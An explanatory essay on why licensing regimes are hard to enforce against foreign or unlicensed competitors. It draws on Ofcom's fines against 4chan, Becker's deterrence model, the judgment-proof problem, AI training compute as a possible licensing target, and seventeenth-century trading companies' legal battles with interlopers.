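# Enforcing licensing regimes against unlicensed competitors across jurisdictions

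## What a licence is and what it takes to enforce one

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, usually on conditions. Governments license pubs, pharmacies, banks, casinos and taxi drivers, and some people in each of these trades operate without a licence. Enforcing a licensing regime means stopping them, or at least penalising them. This is routine within a single country, because the courts, the police and the offender's bank account are all in the same jurisdiction. It is much harder when the offender operates from abroad.

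An unlicensed competitor is anyone who carries on the licensed activity without the licence that the enforcing state requires, even if another state has licensed them. A casino website with a valid Maltese licence is still an unlicensed competitor in a country that requires its own. A competitor's home state is the one where it is based, registered or licensed, and that state may have no objection to the business. English trading companies had this problem with rival merchants centuries ago. It has come up again with proposals to license the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), since a laboratory that cannot get a licence in one country, or does not want one, may be able to do the same work in another.

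### Licences, exclusive rights and monopolies

A pub's licence to sell alcohol keeps out people who fail the conditions, but the pub across the road can have one too. An exclusive licence goes to only one holder. If a television channel buys the sole right to show a football league's matches, no other channel may show them. In British patent law, an inventor who grants an exclusive licence also gives up the licensed right, because under *The Patents Act 1977 (as amended)* the licence confers a right "to the exclusion of all other persons (including the proprietor or applicant)".

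A monopoly grant covers a whole line of business. Many countries, for instance, allow only one operator to sell state lottery tickets and ban rival lotteries, even honestly run ones. A patent is narrower and temporary. In the UK, it gives the exclusive right to use and sell an invention for up to 20 years, so the inventor of a new folding mechanism for pushchairs can stop other manufacturers from selling pushchairs that use it.

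The most important point for enforcement is that patents and exclusive licences are private rights. No inspector looks for infringers, so the holder has to find them, hire lawyers and sue. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that section 67(1) of the Patents Act lets an exclusive licensee bring the case in its own name, but the licence must be exclusive in the strict sense. The High Court held that a licence to a company "and its affiliates" was not, so a licensee can lose the right to sue because of a few loose words in the contract.

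A regulator or a prosecutor enforces a public permit, such as the pub's licence. Licensed businesses that lose customers to an unlicensed rival may have no claim of their own, in which case they can only complain to the regulator and hope it acts.

One product can be protected by both private rights and a public permit. Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, owns the trade marks "Ozempic" and "Wegovy", which are private rights. It also holds the UK marketing authorisation for the medicines, a public permit from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Four websites sold counterfeit and unlicensed versions to British buyers. The sales infringed the trade marks and were offences under the medicines regulations. The law firm Gardner Leader, in *Combating Online Counterfeit Sales With Website-Blocking Injunctions* (2026), reports that the MHRA had already tried and failed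 to get the websites taken down. Novo Nordisk then went to the High Court with the agency's support, relied on both the trade mark infringement and the offences, and won an order requiring internet providers to block the sites.

One case is not enough to conclude that private holders enforce better than regulators. Novo Nordisk had large sales to protect, and the court accepted when it later widened the order that the company had the resources and skills to watch for new sites. A holder with less at stake may reasonably decide that a lawsuit costs more than the infringement. A holder can also settle and sell the infringer a licence. That may be a good outcome for a patent owner, but it would defeat the purpose of a permit meant to keep dangerous medicines off the market.

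### The five steps of enforcement

Whoever does the policing, the job breaks down into five steps. The enforcer must:

1. notice that somebody is carrying on the activity without a licence;
2. identify the person or company behind it;
3. find a court or agency with power over that person or company;
4. win an order, such as a fine, an injunction or a seizure warrant;
5. make the order bite, so that the competitor pays, stops, or loses the means to continue.

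Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has been working through these steps against foreign websites under the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect people in the UK from illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. Although the Act is not a licensing regime, because a website needs no permission to open, a regulator pursuing a foreign site with no British office is in much the same position as a licensing authority pursuing a foreign unlicensed competitor. Ofcom's dispute with the American message board 4chan has tested nearly every step.

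Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies and cannot inspect them one by one. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* describes how it relies on its own research, on intelligence from charities, journalists and police, and on information requests that companies must answer by law. 4chan was easy to notice because the site is public. The radio station LBC reported in *4Chan fined £450,000 by Ofcom for not protecting children from pornography* that Ofcom opened its investigation in June 2025 after complaints about illegal activity on the site.

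It is harder to identify the people behind a service when they want to stay hidden. Ofcom, in *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026), complains that some providers have deliberately incorporated in places that require little information for the corporate register. Without a name, the regulator cannot serve legal papers on anyone.

Ofcom has less trouble with the order itself, because Parliament gave it the power to impose fines directly, up to £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring information requests, and daily penalties raised that to £26,000. In March 2026, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, it added £450,000 for missing age checks, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content and £20,000 for gaps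 in the terms of service. 4chan had still not paid the £26,000 at that point.

If 4chan had property in Britain, Ofcom could ask a British court to confirm the fine as a debt, and bailiffs could then seize and sell the property. If a company has nothing in Britain, Ofcom has to trace people and assets overseas, often with the help of foreign police and private specialists, and then hope that a court there will recognise a British judgment.

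Enforcement fails if any one step fails, because each step is useful only as a means to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that an enforcer has an 80% chance of success at each of the five steps once it has completed the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% a step, it is about 59%. If the chance at any one step is zero, the overall chance is zero, regardless of spending on the other four.

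Because the chances multiply, effort also helps more at a weak step than at a strong one. Raising a weak step from 20% to 40% doubles the overall chance, while raising a strong one from 80% to 100% improves it by only a quarter. The competitor can also work out which steps are weak. It needs to make only one step fail, and it can choose which. It can use a shell company to hide the owner, or a bank account in a country whose courts will not help.

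The five steps describe compulsion, but people often comply without it. LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that only two of the eleven companies fined under the Act had paid, and conceded that some of the money would never come in. But of the nine that had not paid, two had introduced proper age checks and four had blocked visitors from the UK, which left three services still open to British users with the risks in place. (LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines* reports that she said in a radio interview that nine of the eleven had either complied or left the UK, so the two counts differ by one.) Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* also describes four providers, fined £875,000 between them, that had all blocked UK users, though two still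 owed Ofcom information and faced daily penalties.

These are the regulator's own figures, and they do not establish that the fines caused the change. Some companies may have decided that British visitors were not worth the trouble of age checks. Still, the money collected is not the only measure of the regime's success. The Act protects people in the UK, so a site that shuts out British visitors has given Ofcom most of what it wanted. A competitor's withdrawal from the enforcing state's market could likewise achieve the purpose of a licensing regime that protects that market, but it achieves very little if the purpose is to prevent an activity from happening anywhere.

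### Three kinds of jurisdiction

A border weakens some of a state's powers more than others. Lawyers explain this by dividing jurisdiction into three powers: jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a rule for conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try a case about it, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience. The division is standard in textbooks such as Kaczorowska-Ireland's *Jurisdiction*. It matters because customary international law (the unwritten law that grows out of what states do from a sense of legal obligation) limits each power differently, as *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, emphasises.

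A state's power to prescribe extends well beyond its borders. Section 402 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law by American jurists, allows a state to make rules for conduct on its territory and for its nationals anywhere. It also allows rules for conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home, and for certain conduct abroad by foreigners that threatens the state's security. Section 403 sets further limits on all these powers. The effects ground alone gives a government a respectable argument for requiring a licence from a foreign website that sells medicines to its residents.

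Britain has taken similar action against 4chan. The Online Safety Act applies to services with links to the UK wherever the company is based, which is an exercise of jurisdiction to prescribe. British courts can also hear a dispute over the fines and give judgment even if 4chan doesn't appear, which is jurisdiction to adjudicate. On this point states often show more restraint than international law requires. Unless that restraint comes from a sense of legal obligation, Opinio Juris attributes it to comity, a courtesy between states that a state can abandon without breaking the law.

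Jurisdiction to enforce is much narrower. A state's power to seize goods, freeze accounts and arrest people normally stops at its border, unless the foreign government agrees or the state is willing to use force. A British bailiff, for example, has no official authority in the United States.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025 to block its enforcement efforts. On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case, ruling that Ofcom has foreign sovereign immunity, which protects foreign states and their agencies from most lawsuits (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He said the forums had treated American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (The Straits Times, *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*). He added that the forums could defend themselves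 in British courts, and that if Ofcom won a judgment there, it would most likely have to enforce it in the United States, because the companies have no presence or operations anywhere else. He said they could raise their objections in American courts then.

An Ofcom spokesperson welcomed the ruling as an acknowledgement that the regulator was within its rights to investigate. An immunity ruling decides whether somebody can sue Ofcom. Collecting the £546,000 in fines depends on whether an American court will help, which such a ruling does not decide.

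Britain keeps its full power to enforce its law against people and companies on its own soil, including those that a foreign site depends on. If a service keeps breaking its safety duties, Ofcom can ask a court to order British internet providers to block it. An unpaid fine alone does not justify a block, and no British court can shut a site down for the rest of the world.

### What AI training involves

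Modern AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run sets those numbers. They start out random, and the model can do nothing useful. The computer then feeds the model a huge quantity of data, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of an advanced model into assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A licence could apply to any of these stages.

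Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. There are two simple ways to estimate the total.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the software uses, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

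The other method starts from the model. A common rule of thumb for the language models behind chatbots estimates training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, which are the word fragments in the training data. The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token and the four more needed to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens needs about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cluster above could train it in the 100 days.

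Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy for capability, because better methods can achieve the same performance with fewer operations, and a developer who builds on an existing model may need far less compute than the original developer used.

These totals are out of reach without specialised chips. AI chips perform thousands of simple operations at once, and fast connections let many chips work together as one machine. A single chip from the example would need about 2,700 years to finish the run, and an ordinary computer processor, perhaps a thousand times slower, would need millions of years. So a frontier developer needs a cluster, which Smith says typically contains thousands of leading AI chips, and many developers rent one from a cloud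 company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. This makes enforcement easier, because chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop, and a data centre has an address and an owner.

The finished weights offer no such point of control, because they are a computer file and a copy works as well as the original. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can still cut a customer off. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify such an open-weight model. A state can fine the publisher if it has power over it, but people who have already downloaded the file can go on using it. Enforcing an order to delete it would mean going through all five steps again for each of them, in whatever country they live.

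## Why competing without a licence pays

An exclusive licence lets its holder charge more than it could if it had rivals. The higher price is usually the reason for granting the licence, and the holder gets it in return for an invention, a payment to the state or the cost of building something. But an unlicensed competitor can charge a high price too, so the better the exclusivity works, the more a competitor can gain by breaking it.

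If a product costs 60 to make and the only licensed seller charges 100, an unlicensed competitor with the same costs can charge 90 and still earn 30 on each sale. The incentive is usually much smaller if anyone who meets certain conditions can get a licence. If the fee and conditions together cost a licensee 8 per sale, competition among licensees pushes the price down towards 68, and an unlicensed competitor gains about 8 per sale by avoiding the fee and conditions.

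This holds only if the conditions are cheap to meet. If they cost 40 per sale instead of 8, the price under open licensing is also 100, and competing without a licence is as profitable as it is against a monopolist. Some companies may also be unable to meet the conditions at any price. They have no lawful profit in that business to lose, so everything they earn by entering without a licence is a gain.

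Some entrants also have lower costs than the licence holder. In the late seventeenth century the Royal African Company held the English monopoly on trade with West Africa, including the trade in enslaved people, and it kept expensive forts on the coast. Merchants who traded there without the company's permission, whom contemporaries called interlopers, had no forts to pay for. Pettigrew and Van Cleve, in *Parting Companies*, count this as a cost advantage, although some interlopers bought licences from the company, at a premium that fell as its monopoly weakened.

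A licence holder can make entry less attractive by cutting its own price. If it charged 70, the entrant in the example could earn at most 10 on each sale. But the holder would also earn only 10, and it may have paid for the licence expecting to earn 40.

### The deterrence formula

Whether the gain is worth the risk depends on the penalty and on the chance of having to pay it. The standard way to compare them comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from putting the same time and money into something else. On this view offenders need not have unusual motives, because their costs and benefits may simply be different from other people's. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as:

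EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value that the offender puts on each outcome. Some people are indifferent to risk, which means that a 50% chance of losing 100 is as bad to them as losing 50 for certain. For them the expression reduces to Y − pf. If "profit" means the extra profit over the best lawful alternative, competing without a licence pays when:

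profit > p × penalty

Becker used a single probability. It helps to split it into three parts when the competitor may be abroad:

p = detection × jurisdiction × collection

Detection is the chance that the enforcer notices the activity and identifies who is behind it. Jurisdiction is the chance that it then finds a court or agency with power over that person and wins an order. Collection is the chance that it can enforce the order. These three probabilities condense the five steps of enforcement and are multiplied together in the same way.

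Suppose a competitor would make an extra profit of 100 by operating without a licence and faces a penalty of 500. (The numbers are invented.) If it operates at home, the enforcer might have a 0.6 chance of detecting it, be certain to have jurisdiction, and have a 0.9 chance of collecting the penalty. The chance that the competitor pays is then 0.6 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the expected penalty is 270, so it should stay out. If it operates from abroad, it might be just as easy to detect, but the chances of jurisdiction and collection might be only 0.5 each. The chance that it pays is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the expected penalty is 75, which leaves an expected gain of 25.

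The state could try to make up the difference with a larger penalty. A penalty above about 185 would deter this competitor at home, but it would have to exceed 667 abroad.

A detection rate of 0.6 may also be too high. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds committed by large listed companies are ever detected. At that rate, a fine would have to be more than three times the gain to make misconduct unprofitable on average, even if every detected case ended in conviction and full payment. Admati et al. argue that shareholders may see fines as a cost of doing business when the profit from misconduct exceeds the expected fines. Unlicensed selling is often easier to notice than fraud because the seller has to find customers, but a regulator that notices a website may still not know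 who owns it.

Large fines appeal to governments because a fine only transfers money, whereas raising the probability of punishment takes more police officers and judges. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously, which assumes that they can pay.

### Penalties the competitor cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects people who might cause accidents. Somebody with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Shavell found that people with few enough assets take no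 care at all under strict liability (where they must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were).

The same reasoning applies to fines. A foreign competitor's reachable assets, meaning the most the enforcer could take if every step succeeded, limit the effective size of a fine. A rich company can have very few reachable assets in a particular country. If the foreign competitor in the example has reachable assets of 120, a fine of 500 is effectively a fine of 120, and the expected penalty is 0.15 × 120 = 18. Raising the fine to 5,000 would not change the expected penalty.

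Raising the probability of punishment, p, might not be enough to deter this competitor. With only 120 at stake and a profit of 100, p would have to exceed 83%. The detection rate in the example is 60%, so better courts and foreign cooperation could not deter it unless detection also improved. If its reachable assets were below 100, it would enter even if punishment were certain.

An enforcer can go unpaid because an unlicensed competitor escapes or because it has too few assets, and the two are easily confused. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticise earlier writers for using "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and propose separating insolvency from escaping apprehension. Better investigators and more cooperative foreign courts help against a competitor that hides, but not against one that has no money.

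An unlicensed competitor also has considerable control over how much a fine can take from it. It can rent equipment instead of buying it and pay out profits as they arrive. Limited liability then protects these payouts, because a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. Admati and colleagues add that companies already in debt have strong incentives to borrow more, which can limit how much a later fine can take.

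Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, examined one remedy, which is to require people to hold a minimum amount of assets, or buy insurance, before they take part in a potentially harmful activity. Such rules can improve behaviour, though they may also keep out some people with low assets who ought to be allowed in. A more basic weakness is that a minimum-asset rule is a condition of the licence, so it does not bind competitors who never applied for one. The rule makes licensees easier to punish, but it also adds to their costs, which slightly increases the reward for operating without a licence.

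Prison can deter people whom fines cannot, because its effect does not depend on how much money the offender has. But the threat works only if the offender is in the country or wants to visit. States can also fine managers personally, but a company can offset a fine more easily than a prison sentence. Admati and colleagues show that it can give the manager a larger share of the profits or promise to reimburse the fine.

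### Who pays for policing

The probability p rises only if someone spends money on enforcement. A sole licence holder has a good reason to do so, since it bears the whole cost and keeps the whole commercial benefit. If a lawsuit costs 50 and would recover 200 in lost profit, the holder should sue.

Suppose instead that ten licensees share the market equally. Whichever one sues will pay 50 and recover only 20, because the remaining 180 goes to the other nine. Each would rather another licensee brought the case, so quite possibly nobody sues, even though a lawsuit would leave the group 150 better off. Economists call this free-riding. Open licensing also weakens the incentive to sue because competition among licensees has already reduced the profit on each sale that a lawsuit could win back.

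An exclusive licence gives outsiders more reason to enter the market than an open licence does, but it also gives the licence holder more reason to stop them. Either regime could therefore have more unlicensed trade.

Licensees can agree to share the costs of policing through a trade association, but each has a reason not to join. The state can solve this by adding a policing charge to the licence fee, although this makes evasion a little more profitable.

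People's views on enforcement tend to change with their position in the market. The East India Company held the English monopoly on trade with Asia and had spent years fighting interlopers. Parliament then restructured the company and allowed them to buy in. Pettigrew and Van Cleve observe that the interlopers now had an interest in the company keeping its monopoly and having strong powers to enforce it. They conclude that the dominant group of interlopers had wanted a share of the monopoly's profits all along and had used talk of free competition as a pretext.

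A regulator doesn't have the free-rider problem, but it has a limited budget and doesn't keep the benefit of a successful case. Shimshack and Ward (2018) note that American agencies spend billions of dollars a year on investigations, negotiations and courts, and that they also face pressure from communities, industry and politicians when they impose penalties. If one foreign case costs as much as five domestic ones and is less likely to succeed, a regulator that has to show results will probably take the domestic cases.

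A fixed budget also means that entrants protect each other. Suppose that a regulator can afford to track down six unlicensed competitors a year. If there are ten of them, the chance of detection is 0.6, and the expected penalty at home is 270, as before. If there are thirty, the chance of detection falls to 0.2 and the expected penalty to 90, which is less than the profit of 100. A regime that easily deters a few entrants may therefore fail against many at once, even with no change in the law. (Thirty entrants will also compete with each other, which reduces the profit and makes the problem less severe than these figures suggest.)

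### Why customers and officials often side with the entrant

Enforcers rely on information and cooperation from people who often benefit from unlicensed trade. Customers, for example, pay less. The people who bought counterfeit Wegovy may have thought they were using a proper pharmacy, but many customers knowingly buy from unlicensed suppliers. Gambling regulators track the result of these choices with the channelisation rate, the share of a market's customers or spending that goes to licensed suppliers.

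Officials may have their own reasons not to enforce a licence. According to Pettigrew and Van Cleve, the interlopers' allies included African, Asian and West Indian officials who wanted to profit from the trade, as well as West Indian plantation owners who wanted more enslaved people at lower prices. Colonial governors rarely supported the Royal African Company's monopoly, although the Crown told them to. They had to live among the planters, while the company's shareholders were mostly an ocean away. Unlicensed competition can be popular with buyers even when it does terrible harm to others.

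In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title term for lines of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Their examples include Uber, Airbnb and the fantasy-sports company DraftKings. They describe companies that operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban", and mobilise their users for political support.

These companies do not try to hide, so detection is almost certain. They count on the authorities being unwilling to act, and on the chance that the law will change before they are penalised. A successful entrant then keeps its profit permanently, so the formula understates the value of entry. The strategy mostly worked for ride-hailing companies. *Uber Über Regulation*, a study of the 40 largest cities in the United States, found that regulators had approved them in 77.5% of those cities and seemed to prefer them to the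 existing taxi businesses. Established interest groups reduced that acceptance only somewhat. Paik, Kang and Seamans argue that political competition helps to explain why some cities accommodated ride-hailing and others banned it.

Taxi passengers can immediately see the benefit of a cheaper ride, but an unlicensed entrant will have fewer supporters where the licence protects customers from a danger they can recognise, or protects neighbours who vote.

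### Do firms respond to certainty or severity?

In the formula, doubling p has the same effect on the expected penalty as doubling the fine. Many judges and criminologists believe that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this holds only for offenders who enjoy risk, while those who dislike risk should respond more to the size of the fine.

Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tested the question on American chemical plants with permits to discharge wastewater. Their working paper of the same title (2014) gives the details. They started with monthly records from 508 large plants between 1995 and 2001, and ended with a sample of about 23,000 observations from 406 plants. For each month, they divided the suspended solids a plant discharged by the amount its permit allowed. They then compared each plant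 with itself over time to see how its discharges changed with the frequency and size of federal sanctions against it and against other plants.

When sanctions were already frequent and large, making them more frequent or larger reduced pollution, and frequency had the greater effect. When sanctions were rare and small, increases went with more pollution. Weak enforcement was the norm. In the working paper, larger sanctions against a plant were counterproductive at the enforcement levels found in 98.6% of the observations. The authors suggest that token enforcement may destroy managers' willingness to comply without frightening them, and that managers may resent a regime that does not seem to create a level playing field.

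This evidence needs some caution, because two of the working paper's three ways of measuring certainty and severity showed no significant effect of either. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (2012), also by Friesen and Earnhart, found that regulated facilities were equally sensitive to the likelihood and the size of fines, as Becker's model predicts for firms that are indifferent to risk. The chemical plants were also permit holders, with known addresses and a duty to report their own discharges. An unlicensed competitor has already decided not to cooperate, so a small fine is unlikely to reduce its goodwill towards the regulator. The backfiring effect may be a greater concern among licensees, who can see unlicensed rivals going unpunished.

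In cross-border enforcement, the stronger argument for making penalties more likely does not depend on these studies. Once a penalty exceeds the competitor's reachable assets, increasing it further adds no deterrence, so regulators can deter the competitor more only by making the penalty more likely.

### Motives other than profit

The formula predicts too much evasion by established businesses. The plants in Earnhart and Friesen's sample discharged on average 68.5% less than their permits allowed, although federal sanctions were rare. Some of that gap was probably a safety margin against accidents, but local communities, investors and customers also put pressure on polluters. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) reports that in earlier research, mostly on juvenile delinquency and tax, informal sanctions such as a family's disapproval had a much stronger effect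 than formal ones. Unlike an anonymous website, a company with a valuable name or with licences in other countries has a lot to lose even if no court can reach its assets.

The formula also underestimates evasion by entrants who are not doing it for the money. In theory it can account for them, because Becker's Y includes "psychic" income as well as cash. If a group believes that everyone should have access to a forbidden product, and values providing it at 200 on top of a profit of 100, an expected penalty of 270 will not stop it. In practice, a regulator can estimate a competitor's profit from its sales but cannot measure how much the competitor values providing the product, so it cannot know how large a penalty would be enough.

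A government that wants an industry for strategic reasons can achieve the same effect by paying its companies a subsidy of 200 to enter. It can also promise to reimburse any fine, which makes the expected penalty zero however good the enforcer's investigators and courts are. The enforcer can then only take away what the companies need to operate, by seizing goods or cutting off supplies.

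## How chartered trading companies pursued unlicensed merchants

In the late seventeenth century, the East India Company and the Royal African Company had to enforce English monopolies on coasts months from London by sea. A royal charter made each company a corporation and gave it the only lawful English trade with its region. The East India Company's region ran east from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan, near the southern tip of South America, and the Royal African Company's was West Africa.

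The African trade at issue was the slave trade. Merchants also bought gold, ivory and dyewood there, but Horrigan's *Settling the Trade to Africa* (2016) puts enslaved people at about 90% of the region's recorded exports. The company and the interlopers both trafficked in people, and they disputed who would profit from it.

English judges had already struck down monopolies at home. In *Darcy v Allin* (1602), the court voided Elizabeth I's grant to Edward Darcy of the sole right to import and sell playing cards for 21 years. Parliament's Statute of Monopolies of 1624 declared monopolies contrary to the common law but exempted trading companies. The overseas companies could also argue that foreign trade fell under the royal prerogative, the king's power to act without Parliament.

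### Seizures and company courts

Under its charter of 1661, the East India Company could seize an unlicensed merchant's ship and goods, and the merchant could also go to prison. The company split what it seized equally with the king.

Until 1683 the company had to take each forfeiture to a royal admiralty court, which heard maritime cases and usually sat without a jury. Pettigrew and Van Cleve regard this as an important check. The shipowner could appeal to a court that included common law judges and could sue for damages if the admiralty had exceeded its powers.

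When Charles II chartered the Royal African Company in 1672, he let it set up its own courts overseas and choose the judges, and nobody could appeal against their decisions. In 1683 the Crown gave the East India Company the same power. A company captain could seize an unlicensed merchant's ship off the coast of Africa or India, and a judge chosen by his employer could declare it forfeit.

The companies knew that judges in England might object. Around 1677 the Royal African Company asked several London lawyers whether its powers were valid, and they said they were. One of them, Thomas Turnor, argued that the common law "cannot run where Writs cannot be executed". A writ is a written order from a court, and West Africa had no English sheriffs to carry one out. In his view, English merchants there had only the rights the king chose to give them.

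Turnor concluded that English law did not apply in Africa because English courts could not compel obedience there. This suited the company, which could compel obedience itself with its armed ships. The interlopers replied that Englishmen kept their common law rights, including the right to a jury, wherever they traded.

Seizures were also expensive and unreliable. The companies needed ships and loyal officials thousands of miles from London, and local officials often preferred the interlopers. In the *St George* case of 1676, the Royal African Company lost a dispute over one of its seizures. Jamaican courts had tried the case, although it belonged in the admiralty court. In 1682 the company asked the Crown to reverse the decision, apparently without success.

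The companies later had to pay damages for some of their seizures. Pettigrew and Van Cleve argue that even these seizures brought some benefit, because they deterred some competitors and protected profits for as long as the Stuart kings supported the companies.

### Stopping ships in port

An interloper's ship was much easier to find in London than off the coast of Africa. When either company learned that a ship was loading for a voyage into its area, it obtained an admiralty order that kept the ship in port until the owner posted a bond. The owner lost the bond if the voyage violated the company's monopoly.

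A bond put the owner's money at stake in England before he left, so he could not escape the penalty by keeping his ship and cargo abroad, and the company did not have to capture them. He also began losing money at once, since a ship waiting in port still needs a crew and its cargo may spoil.

The admiralty decided whether a ship could leave, so interlopers asked the common law courts to overrule it. One of these courts blocked an admiralty proceeding in 1681. But soon afterwards, the East India Company had the interloper Thomas Sandys's ship arrested, and the Court of King's Bench refused to intervene. England's senior judges upheld the refusal.

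Sandys won *Sands v Child* in the 1690s, after the bond had already served its purpose. The court held that the admiralty had exceeded its authority by demanding such bonds, and it awarded substantial damages against the company.

The East India Company continued to use bonds in the 1690s with the help of William III's officials. In the best-known case, an admiralty official stopped the *Redbridge* from leaving London. The House of Commons responded with a resolution that all subjects had a right to leave England to trade. Gilbert Heathcote, a rich merchant who was an interloper in India and Africa, proposed it. The resolution had no legal effect because neither the House of Lords nor the king supported it.

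The Royal African Company could also ask customs officers to stop goods travelling to or from Africa in breach of its monopoly. In the American colonies, it came to prefer seizures by customs officers to seizures by its own agents. The Navigation Acts, which regulated colonial shipping, required ships to declare their cargoes, and customs officers could seize the cargo of a ship that failed to declare it properly.

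In February 1689 the company congratulated the governor of Antigua on the seizure of sixty enslaved people in Montserrat. The Crown took the people as forfeited property, since a customs seizure did not free anyone. The company was satisfied because the interloper had lost them.

Customs seizures cost the company little, and officers earned reward money for making them. The company could usually claim part of the proceeds, but in December 1689 it told its agents in Jamaica that it would rather give up its share than have its charter "tryed at this time". If customs officers acted under the Navigation Acts, the interloper could not easily turn the case into a test of the monopoly. He could still lie about his cargo, and the company urged colonial officials to prosecute shipmasters and owners who did.

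### Damages and the Sandys case

In the early 1680s the East India Company tested its monopoly in the common law courts by suing Sandys in King's Bench for £1,000. It alleged that he had sent a ship, the *Expectation*, to trade in Asia without the Company's licence.

In 1682 Lord Keeper Francis North, one of the Crown's most senior judges, called the company's forfeiture power the "weakest clause in the patent". So the company asked only for damages and left the passage on forfeiture and imprisonment out of its written claim. Sandys then required it to produce the full charter.

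A 1684 speech by one of his lawyers survives in a pamphlet, *The Argument of a Learned Counsel, upon an Action of the Case*. The lawyer conceded that the king could stop a particular subject from leaving England, and could close a country to all his subjects during a war or plague. But he denied that these powers allowed the king to give one company a whole trade forever. He relied on medieval statutes that opened the seas to all merchants and declared royal grants to the contrary void.

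The company argued that the king had special authority over its trade in Asia because the people it traded with there were not Christians. Sandys's lawyer answered that the king's power to keep his subjects at home was the same whether or not they wanted to visit a Christian country. If that power justified a monopoly on trade with India, it would also justify a monopoly on trade with Spain.

He also expected the company to say that only a single body could keep the trade in good order. He pointed out that the stated purpose of Darcy's patent had been to protect the queen's subjects from the idleness that playing cards encouraged, yet the judges had held it void. They had also rejected a monopoly of trade with the Canary Islands whose stated purpose was to prevent disorderly competition.

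The court upheld both the charter and the company's right to damages. It ruled that the king's interest in controlling foreign affairs took precedence over any right of Englishmen to trade freely. Chief Justice Jeffreys, a strong supporter of the monarchy, nevertheless remarked that it would be hard to defend all of the forfeiture and imprisonment powers, and that the company had avoided the question by suing for damages.

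The company followed its victory with many more damages suits. It argued that interlopers should contribute to the cost of maintaining its establishment in India. Forty-five people, including an interloper called Jeffrey Nightingale, petitioned the king to pardon them for trading in the company's area.

A damages suit was slower than a seizure, and the company had to argue it before judges it had not chosen. The company also had to find the interloper or his property in England, which was probably not difficult with English merchants, who usually came home to sell their goods.

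### Beake, Nightingale and Dockwray

After William III and Mary II took the throne from James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, the companies had to defend their powers before new judges. One was John Holt, who became chief justice of King's Bench. He had argued for the East India Company in the Sandys case, so the companies had some reason to hope for his support.

*Beake v Terrell* (1689) concerned a ship that the East India Company had seized in the East Indies. The defendant first argued that only the admiralty could hear the case. When that failed, he pleaded that he was the king's servant, that he had captured the ship on the high seas as a prize, and that an admiralty court at Swally, on the west coast of India, had condemned it. Because this defence did not rely on the company's charter, Holt could have accepted it and let the seizure stand without deciding whether the charter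 was valid.

Holt rejected it. He ruled that the defendant had to explain why the ship was liable to forfeiture and whose court had condemned it. According to one report, he added that going to an admiralty court afterwards could not justify an illegal capture. The company could not answer him without risking its charter, so it stopped defending the case. It authorised a settlement in December 1690.

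*Nightingale v Bridges* began in late 1689, when Jeffrey Nightingale and several others sued over a ship that the Royal African Company had seized through one of its own courts. Nightingale had been an unlicensed trader in both Africa and Asia. The company's lawyers initially wanted a clear ruling that the charter was valid, so they asked for a special verdict, in which the jury finds the facts and the judges then decide the law. But after the jury gave its verdict, the company declined to argue the law. In mid-1690 the court gave judgment for Nightingale, with damages and costs.

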